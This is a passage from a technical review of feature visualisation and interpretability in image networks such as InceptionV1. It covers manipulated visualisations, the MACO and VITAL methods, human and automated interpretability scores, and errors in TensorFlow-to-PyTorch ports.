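Geirhos and colleagues also altered networks so that the visualisations were unrelated to the networks' normal behaviour. They gave InceptionV1 a classifier that distinguishes photographs from images under optimisation, with 99.5% accuracy on new examples. The classifier controls two gates. One passes the original unit's signal when the input is a photograph, and the other passes a signal that the researchers chose when the input is an image under optimisation. This method let them make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa, or swap the visualisations of all the class units, while the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

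A second method works without a classifier because visualisations usually produce much higher activations than photographs do. The researchers added filters to ResNet-50 that stay at zero until activations exceed the range that photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had almost the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Sabotage is not a concern for someone who trains their own networks, but unaltered networks may also process visualisations differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues made visualisations for the classes in InceptionV1 and compared the activations they produced in every layer with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was roughly 0 through the first two thirds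 of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, for instance, a visualisation of a crocodile produced activations no more similar to those from a crocodile photograph than a pizza photograph did.

This is good evidence that the pictures of class units reach their high scores in an unusual way. It is weaker evidence about curve detectors and other early units, because the experiment did not test visualisations made for them.

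Their theoretical result concerns what one can infer from a visualisation alone. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation for image $x$. Suppose someone has the images with the highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and knows both values. Guessing the midpoint for every new image gives an error of at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. Whatever the rule, for any unit there is another possible unit with the same two extreme images and values for which the rule's error is at least this large. There is also no rule that is guaranteed to tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Such guarantees require strong assumptions, such as that the activation changes slowly enough as the image changes.

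The theorem therefore allows two units with identical visualisations to behave very differently, but it is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often training produces such pairs. Geirhos and colleagues say that feature visualisation is not a dead end.

The main defence of feature visualisation is that researchers rarely use it alone. *Feature Visualization* uses generated images to form a hypothesis about what a unit detects, and dataset examples to test it. Checking dataset examples would expose both kinds of manipulation, because the altered units still respond normally to photographs. It would also expose silent units, because they have no dataset examples. Photographs from the middle of a unit's activation range supply some of the information that the two extreme images lack.

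However, dataset examples also have weaknesses. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that showing only photographs above a cutoff can favour those that barely pass it. A small change in the cutoff can then replace many of the examples and suggest a different feature.

### MACO and VITAL

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, one of the newer methods that try to produce better pictures of modern networks. Fel and colleagues noticed that wave-based pictures of a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs, a problem they did not see in older networks such as VGG. Practitioners usually respond by disturbing the image more for deeper networks, but Fel and colleagues report that this fails on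 modern designs.

MACO fixes the strength of every wave at its average across natural images, such as those in ImageNet, and adjusts only the waves' positions, or phases. This stops fine noise from building up, so MACO needs no penalty and only two disturbances, random cropping and added noise. In a test with 174 people, MACO pictures helped participants predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a class unit more. Wave-based pictures gave no significant advantage over having no pictures.

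MACO's fixed wave strengths could be a problem for a reduced-scale network. If the network learned from blurred or low-resolution images, the images that activate it most strongly may contain less fine detail than ImageNet photographs, but MACO would add that detail. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may sometimes need wave strengths that differ from those of natural images.

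Görgün and colleagues made a larger change in VITAL, which matches the activations of reference photographs instead of maximising the unit's activation. The references are either 50 random images of a class or the image patches that most activate the unit. VITAL records how strongly each channel in several layers responds to them, then adjusts the new image until its activations have a similar distribution. A pattern repeated across the canvas would produce too many high activations, so VITAL avoids it. For units inside the network, it also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit. Otherwise, a picture for a beak detector might include grass, because birds often stand on it.

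To compare the methods, the researchers used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to identify the class each picture was meant to show. The table gives the percentage of pictures it classified correctly.

| Network | Wave-based | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
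| ViT-L-16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

The ranking of the networks by how recognisable their pictures are depends on the method. With the wave-based method and MACO, ViT-L-32 ranks first and ViT-L-16 last. With VITAL, their positions are reversed. A researcher who used only one method could easily attribute such a difference in recognisability to the networks.

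VITAL's high scores come partly from the reference photographs. When the researchers added 20 images from other classes to ResNet50's references, CLIP's score fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. If two networks share the same references, their pictures may look alike because of the photographs, even if the networks differ. VITAL also has to be calibrated for each network. The researchers gave the final block of layers 100 times the weight of the others for DenseNet121, but a tenth of the weight for ViT-L-32. People were also less confident about some pictures of units inside ResNet50, and pictures of internal units matter most for comparing features.

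Neither method has had a controlled test across network sizes. Their developers tried them on several full-size designs, but did not compare versions of one design with different widths or numbers of layers. Zhou and colleagues argue that both methods, like the original one, are still prone to artefacts from their constraints. They instead use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce realistic images that activate a feature. This complicates comparisons in a different way, because it can be unclear whether a detail comes from the network or the generator.

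### Settings to hold fixed or recalibrate

As with the numerical comparisons, a second full-size network with a different seed shows how much the pictures vary by chance.

| Setting | Treatment | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Hold fixed | Use the same list of seeds and show every run. |
| Target | Hold fixed | Activate a whole channel in both networks, or a single position in both. For classes, use the scores before the softmax. |
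| Wave factors and colour mixtures | Hold fixed | Use one set for both networks. If their training images differ in colour or sharpness, repeat with the small network's own. |
| Pixel values | Recalibrate | Supply the range each network expects, which is a common source of errors in ports. |
| Canvas | Recalibrate | Match the size of each network's training images, and crop to the receptive field when activating a single position. |
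| Shifts and crops | Recalibrate | Keep them at the same share of the canvas width. |
| Penalties | Recalibrate | Divide each unit's activation by its highest value on photographs and average the penalty over pixels. Then use the same weight. |
| Number of steps | Recalibrate | Stop at the same relative activation, and report any unit that doesn't reach it. |
| Diversity term | Recalibrate | Search for the weight separately for each unit. |
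| Photographs | Hold fixed | Use the same set to measure activation scales, find dataset examples and identify silent units. |

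## Whether smaller networks' features are harder for people to read

Around 2017, Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the Circuits thread, drew a curve for a talk showing how easy neural networks are to understand as their ability increases. On this curve, very simple networks are easy to understand, somewhat stronger ones are hard, and still stronger ones become easier again. If the curve is right, a shrunken InceptionV1 could fall in the hard middle range, with units that make little sense even though the large network's units were clear.

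A forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, later asked whether the dip exists. Olah replied with the observations behind it:

1. A network with no hidden layer, trained on the MNIST digits, is easy to understand.
2. A network with one hidden layer, trained on the same digits, is very hard to understand.
3. Large convolutional networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR are perhaps slightly easier, and sometimes have clean filters.
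4. AlexNet is noticeably easier, with quite a few units that a person can interpret.
5. InceptionV1 seems noticeably easier still.

Olah warned that these observations are neither rigorous nor systematic, and that people shouldn't take the graph too seriously. The networks also differ in training data, since the first three kinds learned from small pictures and the last two from ImageNet. The curve also doesn't track size. AlexNet has many more weights than InceptionV1 but is less accurate, and Olah found it harder to read. A smaller network is therefore earlier on the curve only if it is also worse at its task.

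### Explanations for the dip

Olah suspects that the dip has several causes, including that weak networks can't express the right abstractions and so rely on a mixture of bad heuristics that is more complicated than the right answer. For example, a small network without room for a dog-head detector might have a unit that detects a combination of a patch of brown, a dark spot and a curved outline. A picture of that unit wouldn't look like anything in particular.

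Another possible explanation is overfitting. If so, readability depends more on the training data than on the network, and features in ImageNet networks are easier to read because ImageNet is too hard to memorise. This resembles the diversity hypothesis from the CoinRun experiments.

The third is superposition. Olah notes that larger networks sometimes store fewer features in superposition, which would make their individual units easier to read. Overfitting could also increase superposition. A feature that detects one memorised photograph is almost never active, and rarely active features are the easiest to store in superposition. Each unit could then respond to many such features, which would make it hard to read even if each feature is simple by itself. Bad heuristics might increase superposition in a similar way.

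Olah's last suggestion is that the pattern may be peculiar to vision networks, or just to the ones he happened to study.

To tell these explanations apart, one could train a half-width network on all the data and a full-width network on a quarter of it, then train a sparse autoencoder on whichever network is hard to read. The table shows what to expect if only one explanation were true.

| Explanation | Half width, all the data | Full width, a quarter of the data | Would a sparse autoencoder help? |
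|---|---|---|---|
| Bad heuristics | Harder to read | Little change | No, because the features themselves are muddled |
| Overfitting | Little change | Harder to read | No, because the features are accidental details |
| Superposition | Harder to read | Little change | Yes |
| Overfitting that causes superposition | Little change | Harder to read | Yes, though many features would fit only a few photographs |

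### An objection from small language models

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the dip exists in language models. In an exchange quoted in the forum post, he points out that one-layer transformers, the smallest version of the networks behind modern language models, are easier to interpret than large ones, a pattern he calls "completely unlike images".

The post's author replied that the curve also begins with networks that are easy to read, so one-layer transformers could be on its left side and today's large language models in the dip. This is possible, but the curve is hard to test without a common scale of ability for vision and language networks, because almost any result could fit somewhere on it.

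Olah agrees that the two cases differ. He thinks superposition is the main difficulty in language models, whose features tend to be much sparser than those of vision models. Another commenter had found a tiny network for modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face) very clean and interpretable. The commenter guessed that words and numbers suit tidy algorithms, whereas an image network has to use many of its weights to turn pixels into anything meaningful. Results from small language models therefore give little reason to expect small vision networks to be easy to read.

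One commenter suggested measuring how much of a network's ability people can explain in total, since a tiny transformer may be easy to understand only because it does so little. Similarly, a narrower network can have the same proportion of readable units but fewer of them. If people can read 80% of the units in both a 256-unit layer and its half-width copy, the number of readable units drops from about 205 to about 102.

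### Testing whether people can predict a unit's response

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a large experiment on nine networks instead of relying on such impressions. The smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Between them, from smaller to larger, were DenseNet-201, three versions of ResNet-50, the wider WideResNet-50, and two vision transformers. One ResNet-50 and one transformer had learned from 400 million captioned images, using the CLIP method, instead of from ImageNet. Another ResNet-50 was *adversarially robust*, meaning its training had made it resistant to tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image.

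The researchers picked 84 units from each network by first choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it. For each unit, they set up a task for online workers:

1. On one side of the screen, the worker sees nine reference images that activate the unit strongly. On the other side are nine that activate it as little as possible.
2. In the middle are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range.
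3. The worker chooses the photograph that better matches the strongly activating references.

All 18 references were photographs in one version and feature visualisations in the other. The visualisation settings were calibrated separately for each network. The vision transformers had only the photograph version.

A unit's score is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 50%. Workers don't have to name what the unit detects. For every network and type of reference, 63 workers each judged 40 pairs, giving 30 judgements per unit. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses and analysed the 76,000 that passed their checks for attention and repeat participation.

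With photographs as references, all the networks scored about 80%. Most differences between them were not statistically significant, and neither larger networks nor more training data gave a clear advantage. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, did worse than InceptionV1. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but these scores showed no matching trend. When the references were feature visualisations, scores tended to fall as accuracy rose.

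In both CLIP networks, later layers were easier to read than earlier ones, a difference hidden by the averages. This pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that large datasets may make later layers easier to read and early ones harder. But CLIP networks also learn a different task, matching images with captions instead of naming classes, which could have the same effect.

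Photographs were more helpful than feature visualisations in every network tested with both. The robust ResNet-50 came closest to an exception. Its visualisations were significantly more useful than those of every other network except InceptionV1, but its photographs were still far more useful than its visualisations. A researcher who compares a large and a small network using only visualisations is therefore using the less helpful method.

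The 80% scores also came from an easy version of the task, in which the two photographs in the middle were among the most extreme in ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on the ordinary and CLIP versions of ResNet-50 with the same references but less extreme photographs in the middle, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of each unit's activations.

Scores dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more than 99% of other images do. With feature visualisations, people did little better than guessing. Units that were easy to read in the first version did not reliably stay easy to read. People could recognise what produces a unit's most extreme responses, but this told them little about how it responds to other photographs.

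### What follows for networks smaller than InceptionV1

The experiment covered only networks larger than InceptionV1, the last and clearest example on Olah's list. It is evidence that units don't become easier to read beyond that size. Any dip in readability would be among weaker networks, but the experiment didn't include AlexNet, any CIFAR network or a narrowed InceptionV1.

The networks differ in design as well as size. ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many weights as InceptionV1 but also different building blocks, so its design could have offset any benefit from its size. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 are a better pair for studying width, but even ResNet-50, the narrower one, is larger than InceptionV1.

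The researchers also took InceptionV1's units only from the last layers of each Inception module, following earlier studies, but included normalisation layers in the other convolutional networks. Normalisation layers later scored as slightly harder to read than convolutional ones on an automated measure, so this difference in sampling may have favoured InceptionV1.

A modest effect of size could have gone unnoticed too. The researchers chose the number of units so that they could detect a difference of 10 percentage points, which they considered the smallest of practical relevance. In their pilot study, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 84 units per network, the standard error of the difference between two networks is

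$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{84} + \frac{0.15^2}{84}} \approx 0.023$$

The experiment would almost certainly detect a true difference of 10 points, which is more than four standard errors. A true difference of 5 points is about 2.2 standard errors, and the planned test required about 2.6, so by this rough calculation the experiment would miss it about two times in three. Correcting for comparisons among all nine networks makes small differences even harder to detect.

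Two networks can have equal scores but different features. Suppose the reference network has a clean detector for dog fur and the half-width copy has a clean detector for grass in its place. People could read both units equally well, so the scores would not show that the copy lacks the fur detector.

The scores also apply only to single units, which were misleading in Gilboa and Gur-Ari's comparison of narrow and wide networks. The experiment on nine networks therefore can't rule out that larger networks have clearer features along directions that combine several units.

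### Scoring units without people

Testing every unit of InceptionV1 in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the workers with a program that uses DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

Let $E^+$ be the nine strongly activating references and $E^-$ the nine weakly activating ones. For a photograph $q$, the program calculates

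$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{e \in E^+} f(q, e) - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{e \in E^-} f(q, e)$$

where $f$ is DreamSim's similarity score. $\Delta(q)$ is positive if the photograph looks more like the strongly activating references. If $q^+$ is the photograph that really activates the unit strongly and $q^-$ is the other one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\bigr)$$

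The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 0.5. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability rises, and the researchers fitted it to human scores for 5% of the units. The machine interpretability score, or MIS, is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs.

For example, suppose $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and $q^-$ has 0.3 and 0.4. The two values of $\Delta$ are 0.2 and −0.1, which differ by 0.3. If $\alpha$ is 6, then $p$ is about 0.86. (The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.16, but multiplying ordinary cosine similarities by that would keep every score below 0.66. The program may divide by 0.16 instead, which is the same as multiplying by about 6.)

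The program's scores agreed well with people's. The correlation was 0.98 for the average scores of the nine networks and 0.80 for individual units, where noise in the human scores limits it to an estimated 0.82. The researchers also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, then tested them on 236 new participants. As predicted, the participants found the first group easier than randomly chosen units and the second group harder.

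### Scores for 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The average per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 scored highest. (One table in the paper includes scores of 0.985 and 0.39, which are probably misprints.) Of the nine networks in the human experiment, the four versions of ResNet-50, including the wide one, came next, followed by DenseNet-201, then ConvNeXt and the transformers. DenseNet-201 is smaller than any ResNet-50, so this order doesn't simply follow size.

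More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The best-scoring units were about equally clear in every network, and the networks differed mainly in their worst units. The networks with the widest spread of scores had a distinct group of units that scored barely above chance. Reporting the whole distribution of scores for a reduced-scale network is therefore more informative than reporting only the average.

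The collection includes networks smaller than InceptionV1, such as small versions of MobileNet, a design for phones with only two to three million weights. If the stated range applies to every network, none of these scored below about 0.80. This is the closest to direct evidence that a network can be much smaller than InceptionV1 and still have readable units. But the researchers did not analyse scores by number of weights, and MobileNet is not a narrowed InceptionV1. Every network had trained on ImageNet at some stage, so the results don't apply to networks trained only on CIFAR-10 or on a small part of ImageNet.

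Wider layers had higher scores, which the researchers took as a hint that increasing width makes networks easier to interpret. When they sorted convolutional and linear layers into five groups by width, the correlation between the groups' average widths and scores was 0.94, but across individual layers it was only 0.26. They measured each layer's width relative to the other layers in the same network. Halving the width of every layer leaves those relative widths unchanged, so the result can't be used to predict the effect of narrowing a whole network uniformly. Layer position might also explain part of the trend, because later layers are often wider, and scores tended to fall at first and then rise with depth until near the end of the network.

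The program leaves out silent units, whose activations never change. There were none in 256 of the networks, but they made up more than 5% of the units in 22 others. A network could have many silent units and still get a high average, so their proportion should be reported with the score.

Training time had a large effect on the scores. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet and scored it after each one. Even the untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. After the first pass, the average score rose to about 0.93, mostly because of the later layers. It then declined for the rest of training while accuracy improved. The researchers hypothesise that the network first learns simple detectors, such as detectors for blue, which is associated with pictures of fish, and then replaces them with more complex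 ones that people find harder to decode.

If so, a small network that has trained only briefly could score higher than the reference network because it has not learned the reference network's features. Scoring untrained copies of both networks, and copies saved early in training, would show whether this happens.

Researchers can also use the score to test for superposition. The program can score directions as well as units, and Zimmermann and colleagues applied it to sparse autoencoders. In one layer of ResNet-50, the original units averaged 0.854 and the directions found by an autoencoder reached up to 0.922. In a layer of InceptionV1 that already averaged 0.912, autoencoders made little difference. That layer may have less superposition, or its score may have had little room to improve. If an autoencoder helped a half-width InceptionV1 much more than the original, this would suggest that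 the narrower network has packed its features more tightly instead of losing them. Scoring a network takes less than an hour on average on one graphics processor, so someone who can train a small network could run this test.

### Measures that describe the feature

Because the MIS doesn't identify what a unit detects, two networks can have the same score for unrelated reasons. Some other measures retain more information about the feature. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts a unit's dataset examples into a representation of their meaning. It then measures how clear their common theme is, whether they contain several distinct meanings (polysemanticity), and how similar two concepts are. The similarity measure could help to match units between networks. User studies checked all three measures against human perception.

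*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual way to score language models' features automatically. A language model writes an explanation of each feature based on what activates it, a second step tests how well the explanation predicts the feature's activations, and the scores for individual features are then combined. Applied to vision, this procedure would give each unit a description that researchers could compare between networks. But two units could share a description as broad as "dogs" and still respond to different photographs.

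Zhou and colleagues asked four people and two AI models to describe generated pictures for 100 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder features. The raters did not know which method had produced each set of four pictures. They rated each set's clarity from 1 to 4 and wrote a short description, and the researchers measured how closely the descriptions agreed in meaning. The study compared visualisation methods, but the same procedure would work for two networks. Raters could describe matched units from a full-size and a half-width InceptionV1 without knowing which network each picture came from. If they agreed on what each unit showed but described the two units in a pair differently, both networks would be readable and the match would be doubtful.

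## How TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of the same network differ

With the same weights and the same image, a network should produce the same activations in TensorFlow and PyTorch. They can differ because the frameworks round numbers differently, because their ready-made layers have different default settings, or because someone made a mistake when rebuilding the network. Rounding hardly affects a trained network, and defaults matter most to people who train their own. A mistake in a *port* (a copy rebuilt in another framework with the original weights) can change what every later layer receives. The PyTorch port of InceptionV1 that many people use for feature visualisation contained such a mistake.

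### Rounding

Both frameworks normally store numbers to about seven significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 1. A convolutional unit adds hundreds or thousands of products, in an order that depends on the framework and the graphics processor.

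If the weights are fixed, these errors normally stay small. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained networks, reports the same accuracy for a TensorFlow InceptionV1 before and after conversion to the toolkit's format. The network's first guess was right for 69.81% of images, and one of its first five guesses was right for 89.61%. The activations may still differ slightly, but a serious error would probably have changed these figures.

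Small errors can grow when each step of a calculation starts from the result of the last. Feature visualisation takes thousands of such steps, which is why repeated runs with the same seed diverged in the brain-activity experiment described earlier. Training takes many more steps. The two frameworks also generate different random numbers from the same seed, so using seed 7 in both does not give two networks the same starting weights.

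### The normalisation error in Lucent

Lucent, the PyTorch rewrite of Lucid, includes a port of the InceptionV1 that the Circuits researchers studied. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton reports that small differences in local response normalisation between this port and the TensorFlow original "significantly modify model behaviour".

Local response normalisation reduces a unit's activation when units near it in the layer's numbered list are strongly active at the same position. The original InceptionV1 does this twice, both times before the first Inception module. In TensorFlow's *tf.nn.local_response_normalization*, the formula is

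$$b_c = \frac{a_c}{\left(k + \alpha \sum_{j=c-r}^{c+r} a_j^2\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation of unit $c$ before normalisation and $b_c$ is its activation afterwards. The sum covers unit $c$ and its $r$ neighbours on each side. The constant $k$, which TensorFlow calls the bias, prevents division by zero, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how strongly the neighbours affect $b_c$.

PyTorch's *LocalResponseNorm* has nearly the same formula:

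$$b_c = \frac{a_c}{\left(k + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{j} a_j^2\right)^{\beta}}$$

PyTorch divides $\alpha$ by $n$, the number of units in the window, but TensorFlow does not. Copying $\alpha$ from a TensorFlow network to PyTorch without multiplying it by $n$ therefore makes the normalisation too weak.

The window size is also easy to get wrong. TensorFlow takes the radius $r$, so a radius of 5 gives a window of 11 units (the unit itself and five on each side). PyTorch takes the total, so the matching value is 11. Doubling the radius gives 10, which leaves out the last neighbour because PyTorch's code averages exactly as many units as the user enters. PyTorch's printed formula is misleading here, because its limits for a size of 10 run from five below the unit to five above it.

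Suppose the bias is 2, $\beta$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.0001, and the squared activations in the window add up to 100,000. TensorFlow divides the unit's activation by

$$\sqrt{2 + 0.0001 \times 100{,}000} = \sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$$

With $\alpha$ copied unchanged and a window of 11, PyTorch divides it by

$$\sqrt{2 + \frac{0.0001 \times 100{,}000}{11}} \approx 1.71$$

The activation is about twice as large as it should be. With a window of 10 and the same sum, the divisor is 1.73 and the activation exactly doubles. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.0011 in PyTorch would give the correct activation.

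The size of the error depends on how active the neighbouring units are. The table uses the same constants and a window of 11.

| Sum of squared activations | Divisor in TensorFlow | Divisor in PyTorch, $\alpha$ copied unchanged | Resulting activation, relative to the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.418 | 1.415 | 1.002 times |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 1.45 | 1.20 times |
| 100,000 | 3.46 | 1.71 | 2.03 times |
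| 1,000,000 | 10.10 | 3.33 | 3.03 times |

This example shows a typical copying mistake. Gorton's paper does not list Lucent's incorrect constants, so the actual error may have been different.

A mistake of this kind barely changes activations in the plain parts of an image but greatly increases them in the busy parts. Larger activations can also change which units in the next layer are active, because each unit adds a fixed number to its weighted sum, and that number doesn't grow with the input. If the weighted sum should be 3 and the fixed number is −4, the total is −1 and the unit stays at zero. If the mistake doubles the input, the total becomes 2 and the unit is active. Visualisations may suffer more than photographs, because optimisation pushes activations unusually high, where the error is greatest.

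Gorton corrected the port before using it, so the paper's tuning curves come from the corrected network. Some of the curve detectors that the sparse autoencoder found closely match the published ones. Without tuning curves from the uncorrected port, we don't know how much the error had changed the curve detectors.

Gorton also submitted the correction to Lucent as a pull request, but it is unclear whether the project's maintainers have accepted it. The open-source software index Ecosyste.ms recorded the last change to Lucent on 21 March 2025 but not what that change was. The introduction to a separate copy of Lucent, which its maintainer is trying to repair, describes the original as apparently abandoned and no longer compatible with the standard software on Google's Colab service. Users of Lucent's InceptionV1 may therefore need to check the normalisation constants in their own copy. Earlier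 pictures made with Lucent may come from the faulty version.

### Several networks called InceptionV1

Even a perfect port is useful only if it copies the right network. The Circuits network is one of several called InceptionV1 or GoogLeNet. Others come with Caffe (an older framework), TF-Slim (a TensorFlow model library) and torchvision (PyTorch's image library).

| Version | Normalisation | Largest filters inside the modules | Name of the second module |
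|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits network (TensorFlow) | Local response | 5 by 5 | mixed3b |
| Caffe | Local response | 5 by 5 | inception_3b |
| TF-Slim (TensorFlow) | Batch | 3 by 3 | Mixed_3c |
| torchvision (PyTorch) | Batch | 3 by 3 | inception3b |

The torchvision version has 3-by-3 filters in a branch where the original has 5-by-5 filters. In a comment in Debian's copy of the torchvision source code, a programmer calls this "a known bug". Judging by the numbers, the smaller filters seem to have come from TensorFlow rather than PyTorch.

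OpenVINO lists 6.999 million weights for the Caffe version and 6.619 million for the TensorFlow one, a difference of 380,000. A 5-by-5 filter has 16 more weights than a 3-by-3 filter for every pair of input and output channels. With the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published, the nine modules have 23,808 such pairs in this branch. Replacing the larger filters throughout would save

$$16 \times 23{,}808 = 380{,}928$$

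weights, which almost exactly accounts for the difference. The TensorFlow version evidently has the smaller filters too.

PyTorch's documentation describes torchvision's weights as "ported from the original paper". That can't be literally true, because the original network's 5-by-5 filters would not fit torchvision's 3-by-3 ones. The accuracies also suggest that the weights came from TF-Slim. The torchvision network correctly classifies 69.778% of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 69.81% for the TensorFlow version and 68.928% for the Caffe one. The first two differ by about 16 photographs out of 50,000.

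A comparison between torchvision's network and the published Circuits pictures therefore involves two networks with different filters, normalisation and weights, so it doesn't test PyTorch against TensorFlow. The Circuits network differs from TF-Slim's version in the same ways, although neither uses PyTorch.

The module names can also mislead. The Circuits network's first module is mixed3a, but the list of modules in the copy of TF-Slim's source code on Code Climate starts with Mixed_3b. The curve detectors of mixed3b would therefore be in TF-Slim's Mixed_3c, which comes after its Mixed_3b.

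Lucent's instructions use both networks. The introductory example loads the Circuits network and visualises unit 476 of mixed4a. A tutorial loads torchvision's network, calls it InceptionV1, and visualises unit 476 of inception4a. There is no reason to expect the two units to detect the same thing, because training determines what each numbered unit detects and these networks were trained separately.

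Researchers often judge image generators by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the activations that real and generated images produce in a later network, Inception V3. Torchvision's version of this network also differs slightly from the TensorFlow version used for the official score, according to a comment in code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The same generated images could therefore score differently with the two versions.

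### What smaller filters do to curve detectors

The change from 5-by-5 to 3-by-3 filters matters a great deal for curve detectors. In mixed3b, the 5-by-5 branch has 96 of the module's 480 units, or 20%. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used a sparse autoencoder on the whole module to measure how much of each feature's representation lies in that branch. The most concentrated features had about 80% of their representation there and were disproportionately curve detectors. No feature lay entirely in the branch, and many were spread across several branches.

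Smaller filters also reduce the area a unit can cover. By mixed3b, neighbouring grid positions are 8 pixels apart in the input image, so a 5-by-5 filter extends a unit's receptive field by 32 pixels and a 3-by-3 filter extends it by 16. Counting both modules, a unit in the original branch can cover an area 91 pixels across, compared with 59 for the corresponding unit in the torchvision version.

The published curve detectors respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Such a curve bends away from a straight line by about 21 pixels over a width of 91 pixels, but by less than 8 over a width of 59. The torchvision network may therefore detect tighter curves in this module, or detect the same curves in a later one.

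A difference between the TensorFlow and PyTorch versions could easily be mistaken for an effect of scale. For example, someone who halves the width of torchvision's network and doesn't find the published curve detectors in the second module might attribute their absence to the reduced width, when the full-width torchvision network might not have had them there either.

Batch normalisation could also make a difference. After training, it rescales each unit by fixed amounts, regardless of other units' activations, whereas local response normalisation lets strongly active units suppress their neighbours. In the AlexNet experiment described earlier, adding batch normalisation without changing the width reduced the number of concepts that had a detector. Batch normalisation might therefore make units in the torchvision network harder to interpret, though nobody seems to have isolated the effect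 in InceptionV1.

If a reduced-scale network keeps the same window for local response normalisation, each unit is normalised over a larger share of its layer. A window of 11 units covers 17% of a 64-unit layer but 34% of a 32-unit layer. A smaller window can avoid this, but it usually reduces the sum of squares, which weakens the normalisation unless $\alpha$ increases.

### Pixel values and colour order

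A port can have the right weights and still be given input in the wrong format. Image files usually store each colour as a number from 0 to 255. The TensorFlow version that OpenVINO describes subtracts 127.5 and divides by 127.5, giving a range from −1 to 1. The Caffe version in OpenVINO's collection takes the colours in the order blue, green, red and subtracts 104, 117 and 123 from them, without dividing. An image prepared for the TensorFlow version would be equivalent to an almost uniformly grey image in the Caffe version, because its values span 2 units instead of 255.

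Mixing up the colour order is a subtler mistake, because the shapes stay the same and the pictures can look plausible. If a program treats the first colour as red but the network takes blue first, red and blue are swapped in every visualisation. Conversion can introduce this problem. For example, OpenVINO's original TensorFlow network takes red first, but the converted one takes blue first.

PyTorch users usually scale pixels to between 0 and 1, subtract the average for ImageNet, and divide by the standard deviation. In *Correct pre-processing for pretrained GoogLeNet*, a forum user asked how this fits with torchvision's network, which has an input conversion of its own. The two steps look redundant, but the second one undoes the first. For a red value $p$ between 0 and 1, the user's step gives

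$$x = \frac{p - 0.485}{0.229}$$

and the network then calculates

$$0.458x - 0.03 = 2p - 1$$

which runs from −1 to 1, the range that the TensorFlow version expects. If the user has already scaled the image to that range, the network's conversion squeezes the red values into the range from −0.488 to 0.428. The image then has less than half its proper contrast.

PyTorch's GoogLeNet turns this conversion on automatically when it loads the trained weights, but otherwise leaves it off by default. Someone who loads the trained network as a reference and trains a half-width copy from scratch may therefore have the conversion in only one of them. If so, the copy can learn to work without it, but a visualisation program or a set of test drawings will give the two networks different pixel values, even if the same code prepares the images.

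### Defaults that change a new network

When people train a network from scratch, any setting they don't specify takes the framework's default value. The table compares long-standing defaults in PyTorch with those in TensorFlow and Keras, the part of TensorFlow most people use to build networks. The resizing row describes recent releases, and every value is worth checking in the installed version.

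| Setting | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Local response normalisation | $\alpha$ = 1, $\beta$ = 0.5, radius 5 | $\alpha$ = 0.0001, $\beta$ = 0.75, no default window |
| Padding for a 7-by-7 filter that moves two pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image | With "same" padding, 2 pixels at the top and left, 3 at the bottom and right | The user chooses, usually 3 on every side |
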